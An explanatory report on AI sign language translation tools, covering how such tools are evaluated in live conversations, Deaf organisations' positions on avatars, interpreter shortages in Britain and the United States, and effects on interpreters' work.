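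G&L Systemhaus, a streaming company, chose the broadcasting trade show IBC 2026 to debut its AI Digital Signer for German Sign Language. Shortly before the show, Nathans-Kelly (2026) interviewed the company's chief executive about the product, including the difficulty of making it work in a live stream, in *G&L CEO Alexander Leschinsky talks AI-powered sign language*. G&L also works with Signapse, which lists an IBC Innovation Award for social impact that it won with G&L in 2026. Signapse's website still lists German Sign Language as "coming soon".

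Awards and customer lists show that organizations want the products, but they don't measure what share of a live news stream a Deaf viewer understands. That would take a test like Apple's on the product itself, preferably run by someone who doesn't sell it.

Train announcements are probably the easiest to sign automatically. Most follow a few fixed patterns, with a different station, platform or time in each, so Deaf signers could check the patterns beforehand. A news stream or an audience question can contain any sentence, and nobody can check the signing before viewers see it.

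### The World Federation of the Deaf's position

The World Federation of the Deaf (WFD), which represents deaf associations from 135 countries, and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters (WASLI) took a similar position in a joint statement (WFD and WASLI, 2018). They caution against replacing human signers with signing avatars, particularly for information that is live, complex or important to deaf people's lives, such as news, emergency announcements and political announcements. They accept avatars for pre-recorded, unchanging customer information, such as where to check in at a hotel or queue at a station, provided that deaf people have advised on the signing and nobody needs to interact with the avatar.

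Under that statement, a fixed sign at the pharmacy showing where to collect prescriptions would be acceptable, but a figure signing the pharmacist's advice about a dose would not. Real-time train announcements fall between the two because they are routine customer information but also live.

Some of the reasoning in the statement is out of date. WFD and WASLI objected that avatars translate only from speech to signing, but a phone can now translate in the other direction. They also argued that digital dictionaries of signs were too incomplete to build from, which matters less for a system like SignGPT that learns from recordings of whole sentences. Their other objections still hold for the systems researchers have tested. A human translator prepares, considers the audience and works out what the speaker intends, while Apple's prototype translates one sentence at a time without information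 about who is watching.

The 2018 text is the only entry on avatars in WFD's *Policy Documents and Report*, although the federation has been active on AI. In an undated notice, WFD announced that an ad hoc group would develop its positions on AI "in the near future". WFD reported that the researcher Maartje De Meulder led a workshop at its 2025 conference that gave participants questions to ask about any sign language AI project, including who owns the data and how the system performs in real use. The federation's president, Joseph Murray, spoke at a summit on sign language and AI in April 2026. According to Boston University's *The First SLxAI Summit on Sign Language Technology*, most of the summit's 220 participants were Deaf, and Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind and Microsoft sent teams.

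The European Union of the Deaf's book *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a declaration of ethical principles for AI and sign languages. The book's abstract, in the catalog of Spain's sign language center (CNLSE), warns that companies increasingly present avatars as a cheaper alternative to professional interpreters.

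## How can a tool be tested in live conversation?

In a live test, two people who don't share a language try to get something done through the tool, and researchers then check what each of them understood. A test set can't replace this, because a recorded signer never reacts to the translation. In a real conversation, a deaf customer at a pharmacy might sign a sentence again more slowly if the pharmacist looks puzzled, or switch to pen and paper if the text takes too long to appear. A tool can therefore do better in conversation than its benchmark score suggests, because people work around its errors, or worse, because nobody notices them.

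### What to measure

| What to measure | How to measure it in a conversation about a prescription |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Ask each person separately, in the language they prefer, what dose the customer will take and what other drugs she uses |
| Task success | Check that she left with the right medicine and the right instructions |
| Critical errors | Compare recordings of the signing and speech with what the tool showed |
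| Delay and turn-taking | Time the gap between the last sign and the reply, and count how often one person starts while the other is still going |
| Repairs | Count the requests to repeat or rephrase, and note who made them and whether they worked |
| Reliance | Note when the two people stopped using the tool, and whether they should have stopped sooner |

Task success and understanding need separate checks, because a pharmacy customer may go home with the right medicine while the pharmacist wrongly believes that the customer takes blood thinners. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on spoken translation apps in live consultations. Health professionals in that research said they had reached their goal in more than 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the quality of communication in only 54%.

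Repairs are harder to interpret. A conversation without repairs may have had no errors, or it may have had many that nobody noticed. Researchers can tell which by comparing the repairs with the errors in the recording. If assessors find ten errors and the two people fixed seven, three went uncorrected.

Reliance is the hardest to test because it shows only when something goes wrong. Researchers should not plant errors in a real appointment, but in a role-play they can dim the lights or insert a wrong sentence, then see whether participants switch to pen and paper or ask for an interpreter. They should count both how often people carry on with a failing tool and how often they give up on one that was right. Because participants have to agree to such faults in advance, they will be more watchful than customers in a shop, so the results will probably be too favorable.

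### Studies of sign-to-text with users

Ren and colleagues tested ReSCUE, their live translation program, with eight hearing volunteers and four signers, two of them Deaf and two hearing people who sign well. Each signer recorded five videos of three everyday sentences, 60 sentences in all. The volunteers watched the videos on a web page with live captions from one of three programs, then spoke a reply that the page turned into text for the signer. Signers and volunteers both rated the exchange from 1 to 5. The signers judged the translation by whether the reply was relevant and correct, so they didn't need to check the English captions.

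In a second task, the signers talked at greater length about topics such as their weekend or their commute. The volunteers had a multiple-choice question in front of them and answered it as soon as they thought they knew enough.

| Program | Translation quality (1–5), first task | Correct answers, second task | Time to answer, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSCUE | 4.3 | 78.6% | 18.7 s |
| Uni-Sign | 3.5 | 83.9% | 20.5 s |
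| CV-SLT | 3.1 | 72.4% | 22.3 s |

Participants rated ReSCUE highest, but the volunteers answered more questions correctly with Uni-Sign. They got 21.4% wrong with ReSCUE and 16.1% wrong with Uni-Sign, a statistically significant difference, although it rests on only eight people. Ratings alone would not have shown this difference. The volunteers answered 1.8 seconds sooner with ReSCUE, and some of them may have acted on early text that the program later changed.

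The test also favored Uni-Sign and CV-SLT in one way, because Ren and colleagues gave those two programs the correct sentence boundaries.

This still differed from a conversation because the signers had recorded their videos beforehand and couldn't see a puzzled face, repeat a sign or interrupt. Ren and colleagues also compared ReSCUE only with other software, so the study doesn't show how many questions the volunteers would have got right with an interpreter.

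*SIGNPAL* describes a smaller test of a system that turns ASL into text and typed replies into speech. The three participants had basic, moderate and advanced familiarity with ASL, and the abstract does not describe any of them as Deaf. They translated signs, adjusted the accessibility settings, recorded and replayed gestures, and produced a spoken reply. They completed every task, the system responded in under two seconds, and its average score on a standard usability questionnaire was 90.83 out of 100.

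Translation accuracy was 83.33%, above the threshold the developers had aimed to exceed, but about one translation in six was still wrong. At that rate, 20 signed turns at a pharmacy counter would produce three or four wrong translations. The participants could still complete every task because the tasks were about operating the system, which a person can do correctly even when the translations are wrong.

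For the tool in the Pixel 11, there is less published evidence from users than from benchmarks. Google DeepMind says it evaluated SL2T in Deaf user studies, but its announcement doesn't say how many people took part or report any results from conversations. Android Authority's *Pixel 11's sign language translation feature looks seriously useful in real-world demo* (2026) describes a video, shared on Reddit, in which the feature keeps up with someone signing to the phone. The video is evidence about speed outside Google's launch event, but it shows one person dictating, with nobody who has to understand the text and answer.

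### A trial with 210 Deaf patients

Searches found no large trial of sign-to-text in a working service. The closest model for one is a trial of human interpreters. In *Video Remote Sign Language Interpreting and Health Communication for Deaf Patients*, Rivas Velarde, Izquierdo Martinez and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 210 Deaf patients at a hospital in Bogotá to two groups. One group of 108 had a routine check-up with a Colombian Sign Language interpreter on a 32-inch screen. The other 102 patients communicated in the usual ways, such as lip-reading, writing notes or bringing someone to interpret.

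After the appointment, each patient answered 13 questions about the doctor on a tablet. The questions appeared in written Spanish and in Colombian Sign Language. Two Deaf translators and one hearing translator produced the signed version, and a Deaf signer presented it on video. Patients could therefore answer without relying on their Spanish, whereas participants in Apple's study of generated signing had to write their answers in English.

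Patients with video interpreting gave higher ratings on four of the 13 questions. The clearest difference was in whether the doctor had involved them in decisions, where their odds of giving a higher rating were 2.49 times those of the other group. They also felt more encouraged to express themselves, more thoroughly examined and more fully informed. With 13 questions, a few differences can look significant by chance, and only the result on decisions would remain significant after the strictest correction for this.

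The trial found no significant difference in patients' understanding of the doctor. The odds ratio was 1.33 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 2.23), so the benefit could have been anything from none to more than a doubling of the odds. Some patients in the comparison group had brought their own interpreters, which would have narrowed the gap. Patients also can't always tell when they have misunderstood, which may also help explain the result.

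If a questionnaire can't clearly separate a highly accredited interpreter from lip-reading and notes, equal ratings don't show that a tool translates as well as an interpreter. The trial's randomization, signed questionnaire and advance calculation of sample size (at least 97 patients per group) are worth copying, but a test of a translation tool also has to check what patients and doctors understood.

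### How researchers compare spoken translation apps with interpreters

Tests that compare tools with professional interpreters are further along for spoken languages than for signed languages. Feinberg and colleagues took 14 passages of doctors' speech, averaging 78.5 words, from recordings of real outpatient appointments. The passages included hesitations such as "um" and unfinished sentences. An investigator read each passage aloud to Google Translate on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. Medical interpreters translated the same passages from the original recordings. Professional translators who had not seen the originals then translated both sets of translations back into English.

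Two researchers compared the results with the original words. A clinician with 25 years of experience, who didn't know whether a passage came from the app or an interpreter, judged which mistakes mattered medically. In one serious error, an instruction to do something every morning, even without a headache, became a phrase about not having a headache every morning.

| Languages | App: passages with a clinically significant error | Interpreters: passages with a clinically significant error |
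|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Vietnamese | 4 of 28 (14.3%) | 1 of 28 (3.6%) |
| Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili | 24 of 56 (42.9%) | 3 of 56 (5.4%) |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

The gap is large enough to hold despite several weaknesses in the study. After a trial run on 20 passages, one researcher checked the app's translations and the other checked the interpreters', so the gap could be wider because one of them was stricter. The abstract and the results section give different test statistics, although both are statistically significant. The speech came from real clinics, but the test did not take place in one. No patient heard the app's translation or could ask about it, and the app never had to translate a patient's reply.

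The interpreters varied too. They had completed four-week training courses, and none had certification from the US national board for medical interpreters. The Amharic interpreter made three of their four clinically significant errors, while the other five interpreters together made one in 70 passages. A study that hired only one interpreter could therefore make software look much better or much worse than it is.

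In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested an app developed by their own university in Houston, covering both directions of a conversation. English- and Spanish-speaking pairs acted out three scripted appointments at an ear, nose and throat clinic, with 18 lines for the clinician and 15 for the patient. The app and certified interpreters each translated every line. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated the audio from 1 to 5 without being told whether it came from the app or an interpreter.

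The researchers used a non-inferiority test. They decided in advance that the app could score up to 0.30 points worse and still count as good enough, then checked whether the whole margin of error stayed within that limit. The app trailed by 0.13 points on conveying the meaning, or by 0.23 at the worst end of the margin of error, so it passed. It also passed on terminology and completeness. It failed on clarity, where it trailed by 0.50, and on the clinicians' confidence in using it with patients, where it trailed by 0.61.

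A high average rating can hide a dangerous mistranslation. If 39 of 40 translations score 5 and the last reverses a dose instruction and scores 1, the average is 4.9, which is higher than the interpreters' 4.82 for meaning in this study. Agreement among the clinicians was also low, at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the number of raters fell from eight in the first scenario to four in the third, partly from fatigue. Some raters may have recognized the app by its synthetic voice.

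The Mayo Clinic tested its own tool, *AI-TransLATE*, for intensive care in Spanish, Chinese, Arabic and Turkish. Bilingual members of the research team acted out scripted scenes, and two bilingual evaluators rated fluency, adequacy, preservation of meaning and severity of errors, each on a 5-point scale. The tool scored at least 16 out of 20 in every language, although omissions and wrong terms made the Chinese and Arabic results less consistent. If the total is a simple sum, a translation with the worst mark for severity and perfect marks on the other three scales would also score 16. The abstract reports no comparison with professional interpreters, so the study supports its recommendation for further testing in real intensive care better than it supports any claim that the tool could replace interpreters.

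Tests with actors and scripts also miss how people change their behavior when an app replaces a human interpreter. In *The Use of Automated Machine Translation to Translate Figurative Language* (2022), six Spanish-speaking patients spoke an average of 90 words per minute with AI interpreting and 46 with a human interpreter. They also used about three times as many figures of speech per minute with AI. Part of the difference is probably because patients have to pause while an interpreter speaks. The software translated 30% of the figures of speech correctly and the interpreters 52%, but this difference was not statistically significant with so few patients. When people talk more freely to an app, their speech is also harder to translate than a script.

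In other studies, researchers ask patients what they prefer. OR Manager (2026) reports on 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients who valued AI for reasons including its speed and privacy. A service needs to know what patients prefer, but patients who can't follow the original English can't judge whether the AI is accurate.

### What carries over to signing

The methods used to test spoken translation apply to signing better than the numerical results do. Researchers can take signing from real appointments, hide the source of each translation, and have a clinician grade the consequences of any errors. Sign-to-text output is easier to check than the spoken translations in Feinberg and colleagues' study because it is already in English. An assessor who knows ASL can compare it directly with the video, without a back-translation that may introduce its own errors. A back-translation into English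 would still be useful for checking generated signing.

The 33.3% error rate applies only to one app, early in 2026, translating speech into six languages. Results from the same software can vary sharply between languages. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* cites research in which ChatGPT translated into Spanish better than Google Translate, but into Vietnamese worse, and produced poor translations in Russian. A good result for ASL would likewise be a poor guide to how well a tool handles Auslan or BSL.

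In a signed conversation, assessors should also record where each person was looking and whether they missed something while reading the screen. They should note how the signer held the phone, since signing with one hand may change both the signing and the translation.

### How many turns are enough

A turn is what one person signs or says before the other replies. Suppose each turn has a probability *p* of containing a critical error, and the turns are independent. The chance of at least one critical error in a conversation of *n* turns is:

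1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a tool has a 1% chance of making a critical error in each turn, and errors are independent, it would make at least one in about a third of 40-turn appointments (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%).

The same formula gives the amount of testing needed to establish a low critical-error rate. If a tool's true rate is *p* per turn, the chance that it makes no critical error in *n* turns is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When that chance is below 5%, an error-free run of *n* turns is good evidence, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is lower than *p*.

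| Rate of critical errors per turn | Chance of at least one in 10 turns | Chance of at least one in 40 turns | Error-free turns needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 2,995 |

A tool that makes no critical errors in a 60-turn test could still have a true critical error rate of nearly 5%. At that rate, most 40-turn appointments would include at least one critical error. ReSCUE's conversation task used 60 signed sentences, so even a perfect result could not have ruled this out. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 turns without a critical error.

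If the tool makes one critical error, it must complete 473 turns in total, with no second error, to show a rate below 1%. Even a good tool with a true rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of completing 299 turns without an error, so researchers who expect a few errors should plan a longer test from the start.

Real errors are not independent. One customer's unfamiliar sign can cause the same error repeatedly, while the next customer may have no trouble. This means errors affect fewer appointments than the formula predicts, but it also makes 300 turns from a handful of signers much weaker evidence than 300 turns from 300 signers. Counting whole appointments avoids part of the problem. If 59 different signers each have one appointment and none contains a critical error, researchers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such appointments would contain one. At 40 turns each, that takes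 2,360 turns.

Comparing a tool with an interpreter takes a similar amount of work. If interpreters made critical errors in 1% of turns and the tool in 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 turns from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### A protocol for a live test

A workable trial could recruit 60 signers and have each one talk with a pharmacist three times: once through the tool, once through a qualified interpreter, and once with pen and paper, the usual alternative at a shop counter. Each conversation would need a different scenario of similar difficulty, and the order of the three methods should vary between signers because people get better at the task with practice. In a trial for clinics, a doctor or nurse would replace the pharmacist.

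The signers should differ in ways that are likely to affect the translation. They should include left-handed signers, older signers, users of Black ASL, people from several regions, people who read English with difficulty and, if they are willing, people who are tired or uncomfortable. The raters in *SignGPT* worked only when they felt rested and attentive, but patients may have to sign when they are neither. An overall average could hide a tool's failure with one kind of signer, so the results should be listed separately for each group, with a warning where the numbers are small.

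Researchers need to test both directions together. If the captions misstate a pharmacist's question, a deaf customer may give a sensible answer to the wrong question, and a test of sign-to-text alone would count her answer as correctly translated. Researchers also need enough turns in each direction to support a claim about it, and a 40-turn conversation contains only about 20 signed turns.

The test should include several interpreters qualified for the setting, so that the standard doesn't depend on one person's performance. Assessors should grade the interpreters and the tool by the same rules. If they read transcripts of both in random order, a synthetic voice can't reveal which output is the tool's, although fluent or clumsy wording still may.

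Deaf assessors should help design the scenarios and decide what counts as an error, partly because a hearing researcher who learned ASL as an adult may miss the same small headshake that the program missed. In the global survey by Atwell and colleagues, many deaf and hard of hearing participants were concerned about inaccurate translation and about research led mainly by hearing people. The British Deaf Association (2025) recommends that, before buying sign language tools, public bodies in Britain require Deaf linguists to take part in designing, testing and evaluating them, and that suppliers disclose their training data.

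Two assessors would independently compare each turn, and at least one of them would be a Deaf signer who knows the participant's variety of the language. The participant could then watch the recording and clear up any doubts about what she meant. A pharmacist or clinician would judge the consequences of each error, as in the study by Feinberg and colleagues.

| Error | Consequence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
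| "I quit taking it" for "I stopped taking it" | None | Harmless |
| A garbled word that the pharmacist asks about | Costs an extra turn | Minor |
| "I take blood thinners" for "I stopped taking blood thinners", which the customer corrects | Would have changed the pharmacist's advice | Critical, caught |
| The same error, which nobody corrects | Changes the pharmacist's advice | Critical, not caught |

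Researchers should report both grades of critical error, caught and uncaught. The number of uncaught errors shows how safe the conversation was, and the number of caught errors shows how much work the participants did to keep it safe. A tool that depends on a customer's excellent English to catch its errors may do badly with a customer whose English is weaker.

Before they start, the two people also need a rule for when to stop using the tool. They could switch to an interpreter after two failed attempts to clear up the same point, when they can't confirm a drug name, a dose or whether a sentence contained "not", when the talk turns to a diagnosis or consent, or whenever either person asks. The researchers would record every switch and how long it took to reach an interpreter, because the rule only works if an interpreter is available.

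The first conversations should be role-plays with known facts, so that a wrong answer harms nobody. Researchers should move to real but routine errands only if the tool does well in the role-plays. An interpreter should follow these errands by video and be able to step in when an error could cause harm. An interpreter in the room would react faster, but people may trust the tool more if they know someone is checking it.

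Researchers should pause the trial whenever someone in a real appointment acts on a critical error. They should also set the number of conversations in advance, because the 95% confidence would no longer hold if they kept adding turns after each error until the error rate looked low enough.

They should also record the software version, the phone and the network connection. SL2T runs on Google's servers, so Google can change the model without changing anything on the customer's phone. After a major update, the earlier result no longer applies to the tool people are using, and at least part of the test has to be repeated.

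## Do the tools reduce reliance on human interpreters?

Whether a tool reduces reliance on interpreters depends on how well it works and on what people would have done without it. If a clinic used to book an interpreter for a deaf patient and now hands the patient a phone, the tool has replaced an interpreter. If the clinic could not have found an interpreter, the tool has filled a gap. If the exchange was too short for anyone to book an interpreter, and the patient would have typed or lip-read, the tool has replaced typing or lip-reading. Only the first case reduces interpreters' work, so a company could truthfully report millions of translated sentences even if interpreters had as much work as before.

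### What sign-to-text dictation replaces

Dictation mostly replaces typing. Google DeepMind compares its feature to the voice dictation hearing people use, and says people can sign wherever they would normally type, such as in a web search, a message or a request to Gemini, Google's AI assistant. People rarely book an interpreter for these tasks. Live Transcribe already captioned the hearing person's speech, and deaf users can now sign their replies instead of typing them.

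Google's testers found signing faster and more natural than typing, but this doesn't show how the tool compares with an interpreter. Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't give the number of testers or any timings, and it's unclear whether "faster" includes the time they spent checking and correcting the English. The result is still plausible, because composing a sentence in a second language is slow. Signers who type English easily would gain less.

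The same feature could also help where no interpreter is available. Under a British scheme called Pharmacy First, pharmacists treat seven common conditions without a doctor's appointment. Atkinson (2025) explains in *Locked out*, a report for the British government's BSL Advisory Board, that the scheme has created a new barrier for people who use British Sign Language. Customers drop in without notice, so nobody can book an interpreter, and the scheme offers no video interpreting. A phone that translated BSL would not take work from interpreters there, but Google launched its feature with ASL only.

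So far, there is no measured change in bookings for sign language interpreters. Google DeepMind published no booking figures with SL2T, and neither the surveys of deaf people nor the recent British and American reports on interpreter shortages measure the tools' effect. At the start of December 2026, the feature had been on phones for less than four months, so even a careful count might not have shown an effect. The closest thing to a measured fall is a drop in pay among spoken-language interpreters at the American company LanguageLine, which blames low demand and federal policy.

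Health services trying AI for spoken and written languages have mostly started with less central parts of interpreters' work. The California Health Care Foundation (2026) lists pre-visit instructions, reminders, notes for patients who have gone home, and routine administrative conversations between patients and AI agents. It describes these early trials as supporting human interpreters and translators, not replacing them.

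### A worked example

Suppose the deaf patients of a group of clinics need 100 hours of interpreting a month, and interpreters cover 60 of them. The clinics then introduce a tool. It handles 20 of the 40 uncovered hours and 6 of the hours that interpreters used to cover. Patients now have working communication for 80 hours instead of 60, and interpreters work 54 hours, which is 10% fewer. (All these numbers are invented.)

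The clinics' managers could use the 6 freed interpreter hours for patients who still have no interpreter. Or they could see how much the tool is used for, assume that it can do more, and cut another 24 interpreter hours from long or complicated appointments where it does not work well enough.

| Situation | Hours with an interpreter | Hours where the tool works | Hours where the tool fails | Hours with neither | Hours of working communication |
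|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| With the tool | 54 | 26 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| With the tool, and freed interpreters reassigned | 60 | 26 | 0 | 14 | 86 |
| With the tool, and a further cut of 24 interpreter hours | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | 56 |

After the further cut, patients have less working communication than before the tool arrived, even though the tool's performance has not changed. The clinics lose the whole benefit once the further cut reaches 20 hours, which leaves interpreters with 34 hours.

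The managers might not notice the further cut if they log every hour in which a clinic supplied either an interpreter or the tool, because the total would be 80 hours both before and after. To see the difference, they would have to record how many patients asked for an interpreter and did not get one, who chose the tool, and whether the patients understood the doctor.

Interpreters' share of the covered hours can also overstate how much the tool replaces them. The share falls from 100% to 67.5% when the tool is introduced, but the tool has taken only 6 hours from interpreters. Most of the fall comes from using the tool in conversations that previously had no interpreter.

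The example assumes the tool works in all 26 hours first given to it. If it worked in only half of them, patients would have 67 hours of working communication, still more than the original 60. But 3 of the hours that interpreters used to cover would now go badly, and the patients affected would not be the ones who gained from the tool. Some of the 20 uncovered hours may have gone tolerably well with notes or lip-reading, which would make the tool's benefit smaller than the table shows.

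### How short of interpreters are Britain and the United States?

The charity RNID counts about 1,500 registered sign language interpreters in Britain and up to 87,000 deaf BSL users, or roughly one interpreter for every 60 users. If each interpreter worked 1,000 hours a year with clients, deaf signers would get an average of about 17 hours each a year for medical appointments, work, court, school meetings and everything else.

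Wales has 54 registered interpreters, many of them close to retirement. A committee of the Welsh parliament called the shortage "the single biggest threat" to a proposed law that would require public bodies to plan for BSL (Senedd, *Interpreter shortage threatens British Sign Language law success*, 2025). Public bodies would have to compete for the same few interpreters, which could raise prices and lengthen waits. The shortage is worse for people who are both deaf and blind, many of whom need an interpreter to sign into their hands. According to *Support for the Deafblind community grows with new funding*, a British government notice, Britain had 8 registered interpreters for about 12,000 Deafblind people before the government paid to assess more.

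The share of interpreter requests that hospitals fill is better evidence of a gap than the number of interpreters. Atkinson cites figures that a deaf journalist obtained from 145 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals in England. The share filled ranged from 23.5% to 100%. Most contracts ask for two weeks' notice, which rules out urgent care. Requests also understate the need, since just under half of British Sign Language (BSL) users have at some point given up on making an appointment.

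The wide range between trusts also suggests that the number of interpreters is only part of the problem. A cooperative agency in the Liverpool area fills every booking for the hospitals it serves and texts each patient the interpreter's name in advance. Elsewhere, 80% of BSL users have been promised an interpreter and arrived at an appointment to find none. Atkinson recommends an app that lets patients request and confirm interpreters themselves, which could prevent forgotten bookings, whereas translation software would only help after a booking had been forgotten.

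There is no good national count for the United States. The often-quoted figure of 75,300 covers interpreters and translators of all languages, so the state figures are more useful:

- Civil Beat (2026) gives Hawaii 30 certified interpreters for an estimated 2,800 residents who rely on ASL, or one for every 93.
- In early 2024, Washington State had 319 certified interpreters, but only 17 held the specialist legal certificate, according to Washington State ODHH's *The Future of Legal ASL-English Interpreters in Washington State*. The national test for that certificate had ended in December 2015, and the state had not approved another.
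- The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota poised to lose nearly 40% of its sign language interpreters* (2024) also mentions a growing number of unfilled requests.
- In a 2025 survey in Michigan, a third of interpreters were over 51 and nearly a quarter planned to leave the field within ten years.

The Michigan figure comes from the Maryland Office of the Deaf and Hard of Hearing's *ASL Interpreter Workforce*. A loss of a quarter in ten years is only 2 or 3% a year, which new interpreters could make up, but the Maryland office believes they are not entering the field fast enough. About 125 programs in the country train ASL interpreters, but only 18 are accredited, and many states have few programs nearby. Hospitals, courts, rural areas and schools have trouble filling interpreter posts.

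Interpreter shortages create a need for tools that can fill gaps, but they don't show that the tools would be good enough where interpreting matters most. Shortages also make it easier for a provider to say it had no alternative to using one. The tools could deepen the shortage if students expected software to take over and stopped training as interpreters. Interpreters take years to train, so a drop in enrollment now would be hard to reverse if the software turned out to be unsuitable for hospitals.

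### What deaf people say they want

Tran, Ladner and Bragg (2023), in *U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation*, asked 32 deaf and hard of hearing people in the United States about software that would translate between ASL and English in both directions. ASL was a primary language for 26 of them. No such general system existed at the time, so participants were judging the idea rather than a working tool. The questions appeared in both ASL video and English, and participants had to identify some signs and handshapes to show that they knew ASL.

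They were most willing to use such software when going into a business, followed by self-service kiosks and informal learning. They were least willing in mental health care, education and formal personal events. They were divided on medical care, and most chose either the lowest or highest point on the five-point scale.

Medical care was also where they had most often wanted an interpreter and failed to get one, yet many of them would have refused to use software there instead. On average, they rated accuracy in medical settings almost as important for software (4.9 out of 5) as for a human interpreter (5.0).

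In the 2023 findings, 29 of the 32 people expected translation software to make services available in more places or at the last minute, but 28 worried that it might weaken their legal right to other help, such as an interpreter. Twenty-six also had concerns about employment, which fits that worry.

Atwell and colleagues surveyed 42 people on five continents between June 2024 and May 2025, before SL2T appeared, and published the results in December 2025. Of the participants, 21 were deaf, 12 hard of hearing and 9 hearing. More than 80% of the deaf and hard of hearing participants expected sign language technology to make more services available. Asked whether anyone should develop it, 13 of the 21 deaf participants said yes, 1 said no and 7 chose "other", often because their support depended on Deaf people being involved. Of the 9 hearing participants, 8 said yes and none chose "other".

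Access to interpreters seems to have influenced these views. Nine participants mentioned shortages of interpreters or limited access to them. One had struggled to take part in discussions without an interpreter or live transcription and thought that technology could have helped. Another complained that interpreters were expensive and often unavailable, which had limited services for the participant and their hearing children. Other participants worried that software would replace interpreters, and two said it should supplement interpreters, not replace them. People who usually have no interpreter will compare a tool with having no help, while people who have a good interpreter will compare it with that interpreter, so they can judge the same tool differently and both be right.

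Atwell and colleagues had too few participants to compare countries with many and few interpreters, so the evidence for this pattern comes from comments. They also offered the survey in ten written languages but no signed one, which probably excluded some of the people who have the most trouble reading. All four researchers are hearing, as they acknowledge. Neither survey shows what deaf people think of a tool they have used for several months, but a survey of Pixel 11 owners could now do so.

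### Video remote interpreting as a precedent

Hospitals have already been through a similar change with video remote interpreting. It still relies on human interpreters, so it provides little evidence about how accurate software is, but it shows how institutions use a cheaper, quicker option.

Video interpreting has worked well for filling gaps. During the pandemic, the charity SignHealth ran a video service in England that connected deaf people and health staff through interpreters. Thirty interpreters took 30,000 calls in a year, and more than 60% of the calls concerned appointments with family doctors. In the Women and Equalities Committee's *Access to British Sign Language* (2025), a transcript of evidence to the British Parliament, Rebecca Mansell of the British Deaf Association described the service as having "an interpreter in your pocket". After it ended, Mansell again waited two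 weeks for an interpreter when an appointment was urgent. Scotland has a video service that runs day and night. The English service made interpreters easier to reach, and deaf people relied on them more.

Video interpreting has worked less well when it replaces an interpreter in the room. Atkinson reports that a third of BSL users had good experiences of health care with video interpreting for phone and video calls, but that they were less satisfied with it in face-to-face appointments. In health settings, 41% reported bad experiences. Connections freeze, staff don't know how to use the equipment, and some remote interpreters don't know local signs. A patient who is giving birth or lying flat may be unable to watch a screen, and one participant in the global survey described a friend with cancer who had to try to watch one while in extreme pain. An interpreter in the building also helps at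 reception and tells the patient when someone calls their name.

In News 12's *Deaf community advocates raise concerns about virtual interpreters in healthcare* (2026), Sean Gerlis, a deaf advocate in New York State, recalls an emergency room where everyone talked at once and the interpreter on the screen could not tell who was speaking. Software that captions speech would have the same trouble. After complaints, the hospital network WMCHealth changed its procedure so that patients could request an in-person interpreter. Montefiore Nyack Hospital told News 12 that it has interpreters on site and uses video for emergencies.

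BSL users fear that agencies and providers will treat video as the cheap default, and some evidence suggests this is already happening. NUBSLI (2026), the British Sign Language interpreters' union, says that providers are refusing face-to-face interpreters to deaf people with additional needs who cannot use the video service. The union's members have an interest in the matter, and it does not say how many refusals there have been. But the complaint fits Atkinson's findings, and a refusal of this kind is the further cut in the worked example.

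Managers will probably be more tempted to make software the default than video interpreting. A video interpreter costs money for every minute, while Google charges nothing extra for its feature, so a manager who wants to save money has more reason to use it in unsuitable appointments. A video interpreter who can't see the patient's hands can also tell the doctor to stop, whereas sign-to-text software may just write a plausible sentence.

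The better hospitals have avoided the problem by using each service for a different purpose. Milton Keynes University Hospital uses video interpreting for emergencies and out-of-hours care, and in-person interpreters for daytime appointments. A hospital could similarly add software for tasks such as asking whether a waiting patient would like some water, without changing either kind of booking.

### What has happened to interpreters at LanguageLine

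LanguageLine supplies interpreters by phone and video to hospitals, courts and government agencies. Michigan Public's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026), an NPR report, follows Yves Valerus, who interprets between Haitian Creole and English. Valerus had a stable full-time schedule until 2025, when the company lost business and began to use NiCE, a scheduling program that forecasts demand. Valerus's income from LanguageLine fell 18% from 2024 to 2025. Other workers' tax forms showed drops of 5% to 34%, although one part-time worker's pay did not fall.

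The software in this case schedules interpreters and does not translate anything. Workers told NPR that they sometimes learned at the end of one shift that their shift for the next day was gone, or came back from lunch to find no more work. Others had a seven-hour gap in the middle of the day. Pauses between calls shrank from a minute or two to 15 seconds.

LanguageLine attributes the cuts to lower-than-expected volumes and industry "headwinds", including new federal policies. It is also testing AI interpreting, but for routine tasks that it says its interpreters rarely handle, and it calls this "market expansion". If that is accurate, the AI is taking little work from its interpreters. NPR's figures can't settle this because they cover workers' pay, not why customers made fewer calls. Some customers may have switched to another company's software.

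For *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed half a dozen LanguageLine employees and concluded that AI was making their jobs worse more than eliminating them. The Communications Workers of America surveyed 161 workers, and a majority reported high levels of burnout, too little time between calls, and frequent back and neck pain. Respondents earned an average of $20.19 an hour, according to the union's *LanguageLine Interpreters Speak Out*. The union is trying to organize these workers, so it has a reason to publicize bad conditions, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

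None of the interpreters in these two reports works in a sign language, but two of the effects could also apply to sign language interpreters. LanguageLine says in *Why Human Interpreters Are Still Essential in the Age of AI* that automating simple calls frees people for demanding ones, such as medical diagnoses and crises. Interpreters would then lose the easy calls that used to come between hard ones. Karolina Yermak, who interprets Russian, told Thompson that the pace leaves interpreters so exhausted that they make errors late in a shift. So patients in the most serious conversations could get worse interpreting, even with a human interpreter.

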